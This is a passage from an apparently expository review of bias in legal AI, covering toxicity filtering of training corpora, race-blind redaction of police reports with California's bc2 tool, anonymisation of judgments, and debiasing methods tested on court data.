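Deleting offensive text from the training data may make a model less likely to reproduce prejudice, but also less able to recognise it. There is some evidence for both effects.

In one experiment in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, researchers deleted the 3.4% of training sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful. The model trained on the remaining text preferred stereotypes clearly less often, although its language skills declined slightly. Deleting the same number of other sentences caused a similar decline in language skills but not the same reduction in bias, so the reduction depended on the content of the deleted sentences. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

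Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added offensive text to training data instead of removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements but also wrote more toxic text. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity. After this, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text wrote less toxic text than those trained on none. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity.

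The results are compatible, because a model can show less bias towards stereotypes and still be worse at detecting abuse. Which matters more depends on whether the software drafts rulings, where it should not repeat stereotypes, or summarises harassment claims, where it must not miss an insult. Neither experiment used legal text or tested whether a model could recognise unlawful discrimination, which often involves no insult.

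Judgments may be safer training data than forum posts, since a court usually explains what was wrong with the words it quotes. This helps only if the model processes the quotation and the explanation together. Henderson and colleagues point out that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, can process only 512 tokens at once, so a long quotation could fill the window and look like the court's own view. Newer models can process much longer passages. A developer could test the effect by training one model with the flagged passages and one without, then comparing how well they identify discrimination in tribunal claims that were not in either model's training data.

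### Why insult is a poor guide to bias

Even a perfect detector of insults would miss most of the bias described in earlier sections. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers to use openly biased language, so slurs in modern judgments are mostly quotations. But as Henderson and colleagues note, legal norms still tolerate more subtle prejudice, and some lawyers feel obliged to use a stereotype if it helps their client. A judge who praises a father for ordinary childcare, for example, relies on a stereotype without insulting anyone. In modern judgments, a toxicity filter will therefore tend to flag quotations that show other people's prejudice and miss prejudice on the part of the judge.

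Gumusel, Malic and colleagues (2022) trained word2vec on case law and found that it distinguished between legally equivalent entities that differed only in race. In *An Annotation Schema for the Detection of Social Bias*, they therefore propose that annotators identify and classify "deviations from legal equivalence", a definition of bias that fits legal text better. For example, two tenants who have each missed a month's rent are in the same legal position. If a judgment calls one "the tenant" and the other "the Black tenant", an annotator could mark the difference, even though neither phrase is offensive.

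In a housing discrimination case, however, the tenant's race would be relevant and the judge would have to mention it. Annotators therefore need to know the law, which makes annotation slow, as it was with Wen-Yi and colleagues' trial transcripts.

Developers could also use a larger set of such labels to check their filters. They currently have no agreed collection of judgments in which experts have marked the biased passages, so they can't calculate how many a filter misses. Baker Gillis attributes the inconsistent results of existing bias tests to inconsistent definitions of bias. Two filters built on different definitions would likewise delete different text.

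Privacy filtering is further ahead partly because courts have already made privacy decisions that a model can learn from. Some US immigration appeal decisions give the applicant's name and others only initials. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model to predict which form a paragraph should use. It had an F1 score of about 80% and was more likely to choose initials when the text mentioned asylum or torture, in line with federal privacy rules. Courts don't mark their own biased sentences, so a bias filter has no similar record to learn from.

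Language is another obstacle because most filters were trained on English web text. Translating a word list doesn't solve this, as Wehnert and colleagues found with Swiss judgments. Tools made for other languages exist but are often imprecise. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese toxicity classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.60 on a five-level scale and 0.70 on a yes/no version. A language model supplied the labels, so these scores measure agreement with that model, not with Portuguese speakers or with judges in Brazil or Portugal.

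### What recent legal corpora filter

Developers of legal corpora in 2025 and 2026 have mostly filtered for quality, duplication, privacy and copyright. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), cleaning opinions from CourtListener, a free archive of US case law, consisted of correcting scanning errors and removing repeated text and faulty formatting tags. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of German text with a legal section, reports how toxic a sample of its paragraphs was, which gives users at least some information to check.

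These filters can affect groups differently even though they have another purpose. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of Chinese legal models, reports removing text with a perplexity above 30, meaning that a general model found each token, on average, harder to guess than one of 30 equally likely options. Such a rule removes garbled text, but it could also remove testimony in an unusual dialect. The paper also reports keeping only Chinese text for the legal part of the training, which would exclude any judgments in Uyghur or Tibetan.

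*Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a Turkish legal corpus whose developers removed profanity, low-quality text and personal details. They also treated documents as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95. All the steps together reduced the corpus from 132.6 million documents to 72.2 million. Two short rulings that differ only in the defendant's name or gender could easily exceed the similarity threshold, and the software would keep only one. If courts used standard wording more often in one group's cases, deduplication would remove a larger share of that group's cases from the corpus.

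Of these projects, the Common Pile has the clearest record of using a toxicity filter on judgments. Kandpal and colleagues applied classifiers trained on web comments to US case law, with a threshold of 0.1. They did not apply them to UK parliamentary debates, although politicians have more freedom than judges to use offensive language. Filtering reduced the number of cases from 6,919,240 to 6,735,525, a loss of 2.7%, but the amount of text fell by only about 1%. The deleted cases were therefore mostly short, and many probably failed a separate minimum-length rule. The published totals don't show how many cases were removed for toxicity and how many for length.

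Stranisci and Hardmeier's results are a reason to check those deletions for gender differences. On web text, a classifier trained on the same kind of comments removed 0.9% of sentences mentioning Western women and 0.3% of those mentioning Western men. Their conclusion that filtering affects women most doesn't hold for every filter they tested. One that kept only text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 33% of the sentences about Western women and 45% of those about Western men. By their figures, the C4 word list would lower women's share of all the people mentioned from about 21.5% to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to about 24.7%. A quality filter that isn't regarded as a bias measure can thus change the gender balance much more than a toxicity filter.

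Only part of the field is underdeveloped. Rice and colleagues studied bias in legal corpora in 2019, and Baker Gillis did so in 2021, although Sevim and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no such work. Research has since extended beyond English. *Gender bias detection in court decisions*, for example, covers Brazil. Developers can also filter more than 100 million legal documents for quality and duplicates. But researchers have rarely combined the study of bias with filtering. No team appears to have measured bias in a legal corpus, filtered it for that bias, and then compared models trained on the two versions.

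The Common Pile is an easy place to start because Kandpal and colleagues released their code and the dataset both before and after filtering. A researcher could list the roughly 184,000 cases missing from the filtered version, set aside those removed only for being too short, and count the civil rights rulings among the rest.

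## Redacting race and gender from case files

Redaction replaces details that identify a person or their group with neutral placeholders and keeps the rest of the document. A judgment in a discrimination case therefore stays in the corpus, whereas a filter might delete it because of the words it quotes. The main difficulty is that people and models can often still guess a person's race or gender from what remains.

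### Finding and replacing the details

Redaction software looks for names, explicit terms for a group, physical descriptions and locations. It gives each one a placeholder that stays the same throughout the file:

| Original | Redacted |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz told Officer Hill that a Black man in a black coat hit her near Elm Park. Ruiz had seen him before. | Victim 1 told Officer 1 that a Race 1 man in a black coat hit her near Park 1. Victim 1 had seen him before. |

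Redaction replaces references to race and gender with placeholders, because solid black bars could make a reader lose track of who hit whom. The word "black" has to stay when it describes a coat, since the coat's colour may be evidence. The next step is to compare the original and redacted versions outside the placeholders, because a language model can drop a word such as "not" when it rewrites a text. Finally, a tester checks whether anyone can still guess a person's race or gender.

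The redacted example still shows that the victim is a woman. Hiding gender means changing pronouns, titles and words such as "wife". Using "they" for everyone would turn "he said she pushed him" into "they said they pushed them". Repeating the placeholders, as in "Person 1 said Person 2 pushed Person 1", is clumsier but keeps the meaning. Tools for hiding race often leave gender in place on purpose. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) kept it because a victim's gender may help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was mutual.

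### Training text and live files

A developer can redact the training text, the case file that a model receives for a decision, or both. Redacting the training text stops the model from learning to link names to outcomes in those cases, but it leaves in place the unequal outcomes, the proxies for race and gender, and any associations from general pretraining. Redacting the case file withholds the details that would trigger such associations, wherever the model learned them. A developer who fine-tunes a model should usually do both, since a model trained on real names may handle "Victim 1" poorly.

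Telling a model to ignore race and gender is not a substitute for redacting them from the file. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, plus one that mentioned neither trait. Christian and Mazor measured how far the log-odds of "yes" in each of the eight versions differed from those in the version without the traits.

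For Qwen, the average distance was 1.34, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. Instructing it to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender increased the distance to 5.46. For GPT-4.1, the distance grew from 3.85 to 9.24. Part of the increase came from a general shift towards "yes". The instructions reduced most of the gaps between groups, but they did not reproduce the answers that the models gave without the information.

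A better method was to send a redacted version to a fresh copy of the model and return its answer to the first copy, which mostly adopted it. The differences between groups were then no longer statistically significant. A court could use the fresh copy's answer directly, but it should not leave the redaction to the model that makes the decision. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the redacted versions it wrote, and Qwen did so in 78%. None of these tests used court files.

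### California's race-blind charging tool

The largest documented use of redaction in criminal justice is in California, where a law that took effect in January 2025 requires "race-blind charging". Prosecutors must make their first charging decision from a police narrative without names, mentions of race or ethnicity, or descriptions of skin colour. They make the final decision after a second review. Some crimes are exempt, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024).

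In September 2026, Walia and colleagues published a validation of bc2, a free tool they built for this purpose. Text-recognition software first converts the police report, which may be a scan or partly handwritten, into plain text. GPT-4.1 then extracts the written narratives and leaves out form fields. In a separate request, the same model replaces the details that the law targets with placeholders, along with locations, hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour. If a case has several documents, bc2 gives the model a list of earlier placeholders so that each person keeps the same one. Finally, a program rejects the result and tries again if more than 10% of the characters have changed outside the placeholders.

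That limit is loose, because deleting "not" from a narrative of 5,000 characters changes less than 0.1% of it but can reverse its meaning. Walia and colleagues found that a limit set too low rejected harmless edits, such as "an" becoming "a". A separate check for missing negations, numbers and dates would catch more of the errors that matter.

To test the redaction, the team started with 4,879 police reports from 42 states. It excluded narratives under 250 words and reports in which an agency had already masked details, which left 1,067. GPT-5.5, a more capable model than the one in bc2, then searched for anything bc2 had missed. A narrative counted as a failure if it contained a single miss, even if it was 10,000 words long.

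| Narratives with at least one mention | Original | After bc2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| Explicit race or ethnicity | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Physical description | 23.1% | 1.1% |
| Any of these three legally targeted items | 98.2% | 3.3% |
| Location | 97.8% | 3.8% |
| Any of the four | 99.7% | 6.7% |

Only about a quarter of the original narratives mentioned race explicitly, so the drop from 98.2% to 3.3% mostly measures how well bc2 finds names, including those of officers and witnesses. Finding every name is hard. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026 to remove personal details, missed at least one name in 66.6% of the narratives, and Microsoft's older Presidio missed at least one in 71.3%.

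The 3.3% may be slightly optimistic because Walia and colleagues measured the improved version of bc2 on the same reports they had used to find its mistakes. The first version had left at least one of the four kinds of detail in 30.0% of narratives, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white female. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged details that bc2 was not meant to remove, such as height, which could make the 3.3% too high.

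The team also corrected GPT-5.5's results statistically, using 103 documents that a person had checked. But only 25 of these had at least 250 words, the minimum for the main test. Even if the person had agreed with GPT-5.5 on all 25, its true error rate on documents of that length could be as high as 11%.

### One missed name

A redaction tool can find nearly every detail it should remove and still miss at least one in most documents. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested bc2's predecessor on 30 narratives that contained about 100 such details each, and it found 97% of them. If misses are independent, the chance that the tool misses nothing in a narrative is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In the 2026 test, the same tool left a name in 95.5% of narratives, but it needed to be adapted to each police force's reports, and nobody had done this.

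A missed name reveals more when the software uses the same placeholder for a person throughout the file. If it replaces a suspect's name with "Suspect 1" 40 times and misses it once, a reader can connect the name to everything "Suspect 1" did. Software may also miss some groups' names more often than others'. *Behind the Mask* (2022) examines whether masking tools do this with names associated with particular racial groups or genders. A tool that recognises "Smith" more reliably than "Nguyen" would protect white defendants best, so a court should calculate the miss rate separately for each group.

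### Use in 2025

Prosecutors used bc2 for at least 119,030 race-blind reviews in 2025. Many of these reviews probably used earlier instructions that missed more, because the validation wasn't complete until 2026. Offices reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports bc2 processed, but this figure includes only failures that prosecutors noticed and recorded. Contra Costa County recorded 678 such failures in 17,933 referred cases, or 3.8%, while San Luis Obispo recorded two in 10,737. Los Angeles, which carried out almost half of all the reviews, gave no breakdown. The combined rate for all counties except Los Angeles was 1.6%.

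Those counties gave another reason more than three times as often, in 3,680 instances: the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. An office would have to fix this by changing who receives the file first, since better software would not help. A court that wanted judges to see a redacted file would face the same problem.

Adoption has also been uneven. Of California's 58 county offices, 29 reported using bc2, 17 used something else and five were not complying with the law. San Francisco's district attorney said the office needed an estimated $1.4 million for software and about seven staff, according to Law360. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built its own system after concluding that using an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data-security law.

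### Testing whether race can still be guessed

Removing every listed detail would still leave clues to a person's race in a report. To measure what remains, Walia and colleagues used the 1,445 reports that stated the race of a single arrested person. The language model grok-4.3 scored each report on many clues, such as names, clothing, vehicles, religion and neighbourhood. A score near 100 meant the clue suggested a non-white person, and a score near 0 meant the opposite. For each kind of redaction, the team left out the clues it would remove and trained simple statistical models to predict from the remaining scores whether the person was non-white.

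The predictions were measured by AUC, calculated within each county. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen report about a non-white person a higher score than a randomly chosen report about a white person from the same county. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information available | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
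| After the legally required redaction | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| After bc2's further redactions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Baseline: county demographics, alleged offences and the narrative's structure | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The prosecutor has to know the county and the alleged offence, so the baseline of 0.529 is roughly the lowest achievable score. With the legally required redaction, the score is 0.702, which is 0.173 above the baseline. Removing locations and more physical descriptions lowers the score to 0.627, which reduces that gap by 0.075, or 43.1% (calculated before rounding). About a third of the original signal above the baseline remains (0.098 of 0.292). The confidence intervals are wide, so the true reduction could be quite different from 43.1%.

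The test assumes perfect redaction, because the team dropped whole categories of clue instead of using bc2's actual output. Any names that bc2 missed would add to the remaining signal. The test could also overstate that signal, because grok-4.3 scored unredacted narratives, and a suspect's name may have influenced how it scored the clothing or the car.

People may also be worse than models at guessing a suspect's race from a redacted report. In the 2021 study, a member of the research team read redacted reports and tried to identify those with a Black suspect. The reader's AUC was 0.65 for single reports and 0.70 for pairs, close to the 0.63 that a model achieved from the alleged offences alone. A model given the redacted reports reached 0.75. Redaction that works for a human reader may therefore not be enough for a language model.

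### Effects on charging decisions

No published study has shown that redaction changed charging decisions. The best direct evidence comes from a 2021 pilot by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues in the district attorney's office of a large US county. A computer randomly selected up to 20 felony cases a day for redacted review, but supervisors could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the review. The researchers therefore treated the pilot as a quasi-experiment and adjusted for differences between the cases.

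Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the suspects whose cases had a redacted review and 52% of the others. After adjustment for the alleged crime, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other factors, the odds of a charge with redaction were 0.9 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. If the charging rate without redaction is 52%, this interval corresponds to a rate of about 39% to 60% with redaction, so the pilot could have missed a large effect. With just over 400 redacted reviews, the estimates for each racial group were even less certain.

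There may also have been little bias to remove. The researchers analysed six years of earlier decisions in the same office and found no significant difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and similar white suspects. *Race and Class* (Robertson, Baughman and Wright, 2019) reported a similar result after giving prosecutors five versions of an invented case, one of which left out the suspect's race and class. Robertson told ScienceBlog that the prosecutors' decisions did not differ. However, people may be more careful in a study than at work.

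In the pilot, prosecutors recommended charges in 68% of cases after reading the redacted report, compared with 57% after seeing the full file. The full file also included photos, videos and later reports, so the difference does not show that learning a suspect's race made prosecutors more lenient. They may also have felt less empathy for "Suspect 1" than for a named person. If so, redaction could make decisions harsher for everyone without changing the racial gap.

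A much larger trial should give a clearer answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to redacted or ordinary review. Their main question is whether redaction narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They estimated an 81% chance of detecting the effect if the gap was 2.75 percentage points and redaction removed 90% of it. Walia and colleagues report that the trial has finished but give no results.

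### Anonymised judgments and prediction accuracy

Courts anonymise judgments to protect privacy, but this may not hide which groups a person belongs to. "A., a Nigerian mother of two" omits the woman's name but reveals her nationality and gender. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues, 2023) describes how the court combines software with human experts, and how pretraining models on legal text improved the software's suggestions. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports that software that only recognises names is often insufficient for legal documents.

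Anonymising cases seems to reduce the accuracy of legal judgment prediction only slightly. In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) trained models on about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether a state had violated someone's rights. They then replaced names, places and similar details with general labels in both the training and the test cases, and trained the models again. The macro-F1 of the best model, a version of BERT adapted to long documents, fell from 82.0 to 80.1. The scores of three other models fell by less than one point.

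Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that the larger drop indicates bias in the BERT model. It could also have a legitimate cause, since place names can indicate which state is accused, and some states have a record of the same violation. An unchanged score would be just as weak as evidence that a model is unbiased, because the model may never have used names or may have switched to proxies. The software also left pronouns in place, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about gender.

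More importantly, the study measured accuracy, not fairness. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10 of 100 valid claims from each of two groups. If anonymisation changes this to 5 from one group and 15 from the other, accuracy on these claims stays at 90%, but the second group's error rate is now ten points higher. To test for such a gap, a court needs the group labels, which it should store separately from the redacted text.

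Anonymisation also becomes weaker as models improve. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that language models could often identify people in anonymised Wikipedia articles but struggled with Swiss rulings. Newer models can search the web and combine small clues. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used such models to link 6 of 24 published interviews with scientists to specific research papers. Court rulings may be harder to trace than interviews, but the 2023 result is no longer strong reassurance. A court that gives a model a redacted file should turn off web search, because a model that identifies the defendant can also find out their race.

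### When the hidden trait matters

Some cases can't be understood without the redacted trait. A judge can't decide whether an employer underpaid a woman because of her gender if the file hides everyone's gender. In a sexual violence case, removing references to anatomy or pregnancy may remove evidence. An asylum claim may depend on how a country treats the applicant's ethnic group, and a court can't check a placeholder like "Ethnicity 1" against reports about that country.

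bc2 replaces each race with a numbered placeholder, so a prosecutor can still see that a suspect and a victim belong to different groups, which may point to a hate crime. But the prosecutor can't tell whether the suspect's words were a slur against the victim's group.

A broader objection is that knowing a person's group can sometimes make a decision fairer. If police stop young Black men more often than others for the same behaviour, a prosecutor who knows a suspect's race might give less weight to a string of minor arrests. A prosecutor who reads a redacted file can't make that adjustment. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a similar concern that anonymous job applications prevent employers from making allowances for minority candidates. They also cite research suggesting that prosecutors may treat women more leniently. If so, hiding gender could increase charges against women.

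Redaction also can't correct unequal treatment by police that already shaped the file. Walia and colleagues warn that if most people arrested in a county belong to one group, a prosecutor may assume every unnamed suspect does too and treat them all more harshly.

Redaction is most justified when the trait is legally irrelevant and there is reason to think it influences decisions. A clerk could first set aside cases where the law makes race or gender relevant. For the rest, the court could record a decision from the redacted file before opening the full one, and require a written reason for any change. Testers could then compare how often decisions change for each group and check whether the reasons refer to new evidence.

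## Reducing bias during and after training

Redacting a file withholds information from a model but doesn't remove the model's learned associations, which a missed name or a proxy can still trigger. Debiasing changes the model itself. Developers can edit word embeddings after training, add a penalty to the training loss, or fine-tune the model on selected text. A court that rents a commercial model usually can't do any of this and has to rely on instructions in the prompt. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2016 and 2023, and results on court data have mostly been disappointing.

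### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known early method in 2016. It edits word embeddings after training. In its simplest form, it uses the arrow from "he" to "she", the same gender direction that Sevim and colleagues later used to score crime words. If g is this arrow scaled to length 1 and w is a word's embedding, the edited embedding is:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

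Suppose g is (0.6, 0.8) and w, the vector for "burglary", is (0.5, −1.0). Then w · g is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, so the word leans male. Subtracting −0.50 × (0.6, 0.8) from w gives (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this new vector with g is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so "burglary" no longer leans either way. The developer repeats this for every word except those whose meaning includes gender, such as "mother".

The method is weak because it leaves most of the relationships between words intact. Suppose "childcare" starts at (0.2, 1.1), which leans female. The same subtraction moves it to (−0.4, 0.3). "Childcare" and "burglary" now both score zero on the gender direction, but they point in exactly opposite directions, so anyone who knows that "burglary" used to lean male can guess that "childcare" leaned female.

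Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real embeddings of general English. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, leaving out words such as "father", and had a program sort the edited embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 edited words, and it correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others. Another method, which concentrates gender in one number during training so that developers can delete it, did worse on this test, because the classifier was still correct for 96.5% of the words.

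This matters for court models because they can usually disadvantage women without relying on the word "she". After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A model that has learned to treat one of these jobs as a sign of low income, for example, may treat the others the same way.

Sevim and colleagues applied debiasing to legal embeddings in 2022 and included two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests among their five measures of bias. To check whether the edited words had kept their meanings, they also used the embeddings to label parts of speech and predict court decisions. They report that the embeddings remained usable. However, they used the court task only to detect a loss of performance, so it doesn't show whether the predictions became fairer to women or men.

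### Fine-tuning legal BERT models

Bozdağ and colleagues proposed reducing gender bias in legal BERT models by fine-tuning them on text from the European Court of Human Rights, because BERT models have no fixed list of embeddings to edit. They measured bias with their crime templates, which can't show whether a model's predictions in real cases changed.

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* proposes new ways to measure and reduce the links that general BERT-type models make between gender and professions. Developers of court models could use the method for reducing them, but they would still have to test it on legal decisions.

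### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a model can score well overall while failing a small group. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, compared several training methods meant to prevent this, using small BERT-type models and data from four court systems:

| Court | Cases | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
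|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 11,000 | Which rights the state violated | Applicant's gender and age, accused state |
| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | Area of law | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative decision |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Over 85,000 | Approval or dismissal | Language, region, area of law |
| Chinese criminal courts | About 100,000 | Length of prison term, in six bands | Defendant's gender, region |

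They counted a model as fair if its macro-F1 was similar for every group. A model can pass this test of equal prediction quality while copying judges who treated the groups unequally.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to the group with the higher loss. After each batch of cases, the program multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power of its loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose men and women each start with a weight of 0.50, and the loss is 0.40 for men and 0.90 for women. The products are 0.50 × e^0.40 = 0.75 and 0.50 × e^0.90 = 1.23, so the new weights are 0.38 for men and 0.62 for women. Errors in women's cases now change the model more than errors in men's.

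Adversarial removal instead tries to make the group unrecognisable. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to guess the person's group from the main model's internal numbers, and the main model's loss becomes:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

Here λ sets the strength of the method. With a prediction loss of 0.50 and λ at 0.5, the total is 0.40 if the adversary guesses the group well, with a loss of 0.20. If the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, its loss is 0.69 and the total falls to about 0.15. Training therefore favours internal numbers that make the group hard to guess, as long as the prediction loss doesn't rise too much.

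The table shows some of the results. Each cell gives the average macro-F1 across groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group.

| Groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court, applicant's gender | 57.5 / 54.4 | 56.3 / 55.0 | 54.6 / 51.5 |
| European Court, accused state | 53.2 / 44.9 | 55.0 / 49.8 | 53.8 / 47.9 |
| Switzerland, language | 67.8 / 65.0 | 70.5 / 69.9 | 62.6 / 59.0 |
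| Switzerland, area of law | 69.4 / 56.9 | 57.5 / 52.6 | 65.6 / 50.0 |
| China, defendant's gender | 60.2 / 60.1 | 59.2 / 57.9 | 53.3 / 52.1 |
| US, direction of decision | 78.1 / 76.6 | 77.1 / 75.4 | 41.0 / 40.3 |

Group DRO raised the worst-served group's score in four of the ten ways of grouping the cases and lowered it in six. Adversarial removal raised it in only one. Some of Group DRO's gains came from drawing equal numbers of cases from each group. When cases were grouped by accused state, this simpler change alone raised the lowest score from 44.9 to 48.9, compared with 49.8 for Group DRO.

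The last row shows that a method can reduce a gap without helping anyone. Adversarial removal halved the spread between liberal and conservative decisions, from a standard deviation of 1.6 points to 0.8, the lowest of any method, but it did so by making the model nearly useless for both.

Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that no method reduced the gaps consistently. One reason may be that the groups' problems had different causes. The smallest group had the lowest scores in only four of the ten comparisons. At the European Court, women brought about a quarter of the cases in which the applicant's gender was known, yet the model scored higher on their cases (60.6) than on men's (54.4). The paper's text gives this gap as 16.2 points, but the scores differ by 6.2.

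### A null result on human rights cases

In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) tested four debiasing methods on 4,500 European Court of Human Rights cases, each involving a violation of one of five articles. With ordinary training, macro-F1 scores for cases against Eastern European states and cases against other states differed by only 0.2 points. All four methods increased the difference, to between 0.5 and 3.0 points.

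This is weaker evidence against debiasing than it seems, because there was almost no gap to close. The test set was also small. If it had the same mix as the training set, only about 100 of its 500 cases were against states outside Eastern Europe, and an accuracy of 83% on 100 cases has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The scores are averages of the best three of five training runs, which hides some of the variation a developer would see.

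The gap between groups can widen even when a model improves for both. One method, which penalises overconfident predictions, raised the score for Eastern European states from 83.1 to 84.2 and the score for the other states from 83.3 to 87.1. The gap grew from 0.2 to 2.9 points, so a tester who looked only at the gap would have rejected this model.

### A test with five training runs and two controls

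In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran a more thorough test on cases from the same court. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT on a collection of 11,000 cases to identify which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in each. "SCM" stands for the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that people stereotype groups by warmth (whether the group seems well-intentioned) and competence.

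The method uses 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "competent" and "incompetent". When both words of a pair appear in a batch of training text, the program compares the model's internal numbers for them, h₁ and h₂, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = max(0, cos(h₁, h₂) + 0.5)

Training pushes opposites apart by penalizing any cosine similarity between them above −0.5. A similarity of 0.3, for example, gives a penalty of 0.8. The link to fairness is indirect, as stated in the paper, because moving "honest" away from "deceptive" does not stop a model from associating Roma applicants with either word.

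Before the experiment, the researchers set a target of reducing the demographic parity difference by at least 0.05. They trained the model five times with the penalty and five times without it, using the same five random starting points. The fairness figures are averages over the seven articles with enough test cases.

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
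| Demographic parity difference, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Equalized odds difference, ethnicity | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Equalized odds difference, gender | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Change in prediction when only the top 5% of tokens remain | 0.128 | 0.170 |

Neither parity difference came close to the target. The equalized odds difference worsened for ethnicity and improved for gender, though by less than the usual variation between runs. The researchers had chosen the penalty's strength to favor accuracy, so another strength might have shown a benefit. But when they compared four fixed strengths over all five runs, none reduced the average parity difference for gender or ethnicity.

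The last row of the table measures how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. Software estimated how much each token contributed to a prediction, kept the top 5% and masked the rest. If those tokens drove the prediction, it should hardly change. In all five runs, it changed more with the penalty than without it, so the highlighted words would have been a less reliable guide for a judge trying to understand the model's output. However, the score may partly reflect how a model reacts to nearly blank text, because under ordinary training the prediction changed by almost the same amount whether the software kept 1% of the tokens or 10%.

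In one of two controls, El Kacemi and colleagues paired the same words at random, so "honest" might be matched with "inefficient". The results were much the same, with fairness unchanged and explanations worse. The damage to the explanations therefore came from pushing words apart, whatever the words meant.

In the other control, the researchers replaced the opposites with pairs such as "man" and "woman", or a minority term and "citizen". The parity differences again barely changed. They present this as a test of conventional debiasing, but the result is weak evidence about it. Their formula pushes "man" and "woman" further apart, whereas conventional methods make neutral words equally close to both.

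### Weak group labels

The study's biggest weakness is how it assigned cases to groups. The court's data doesn't include the applicants' gender or ethnicity, so the researchers searched each document for keywords. The gender list has 40 words, including "she" and "mother" but also "he" and "father", and the researchers put a document in the "protected" group if it contained any of them. This put 931 of the 1,000 test documents in that group and 69 in the other. The study therefore compared documents with and without gendered words, which doesn't show whether the model treats women and men differently.

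The small group also makes the estimates imprecise. In one run, the gender parity difference for the right to a fair trial fell by 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.100 to a rise of 0.050. That result is compatible with a reduction twice as large as the target.

The ethnicity split, 136 documents against 864, is more useful but still rough. Its 23 keywords include "Roma" and "Kurdish", but also "asylum", "Christian" and "minority", which can appear in a file for reasons unrelated to the applicant's ethnicity. A stricter search with name-recognition software found only 59 documents and led to the same conclusion. About 80% of the training documents were also longer than the model's limit of 512 tokens, so the researchers kept only the first and last 256. A keyword in the middle would determine a document's group without being in the model's input.

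Even with perfect labels, a demographic parity difference of zero would be a questionable goal for this task. A file that mentions asylum probably concerns different rights from one about slow court proceedings, so an accurate model should assign them different articles. The equalized odds difference is a better measure here because it compares the model's errors across groups.

A repeat of the experiment could use the gender labels in FairLex, which also contain errors but are better because they at least separate women from men. FairLex identifies the applicant's gender from pronouns and other gendered words, and its training set for the European Court has 4,187 cases brought by men and 1,507 by women.

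### Fine-tuning and instructing larger models

Because large language models can answer legal questions without task-specific training, developers can also fine-tune them on examples where identity makes no difference, or tell them in the prompt to disregard identity.

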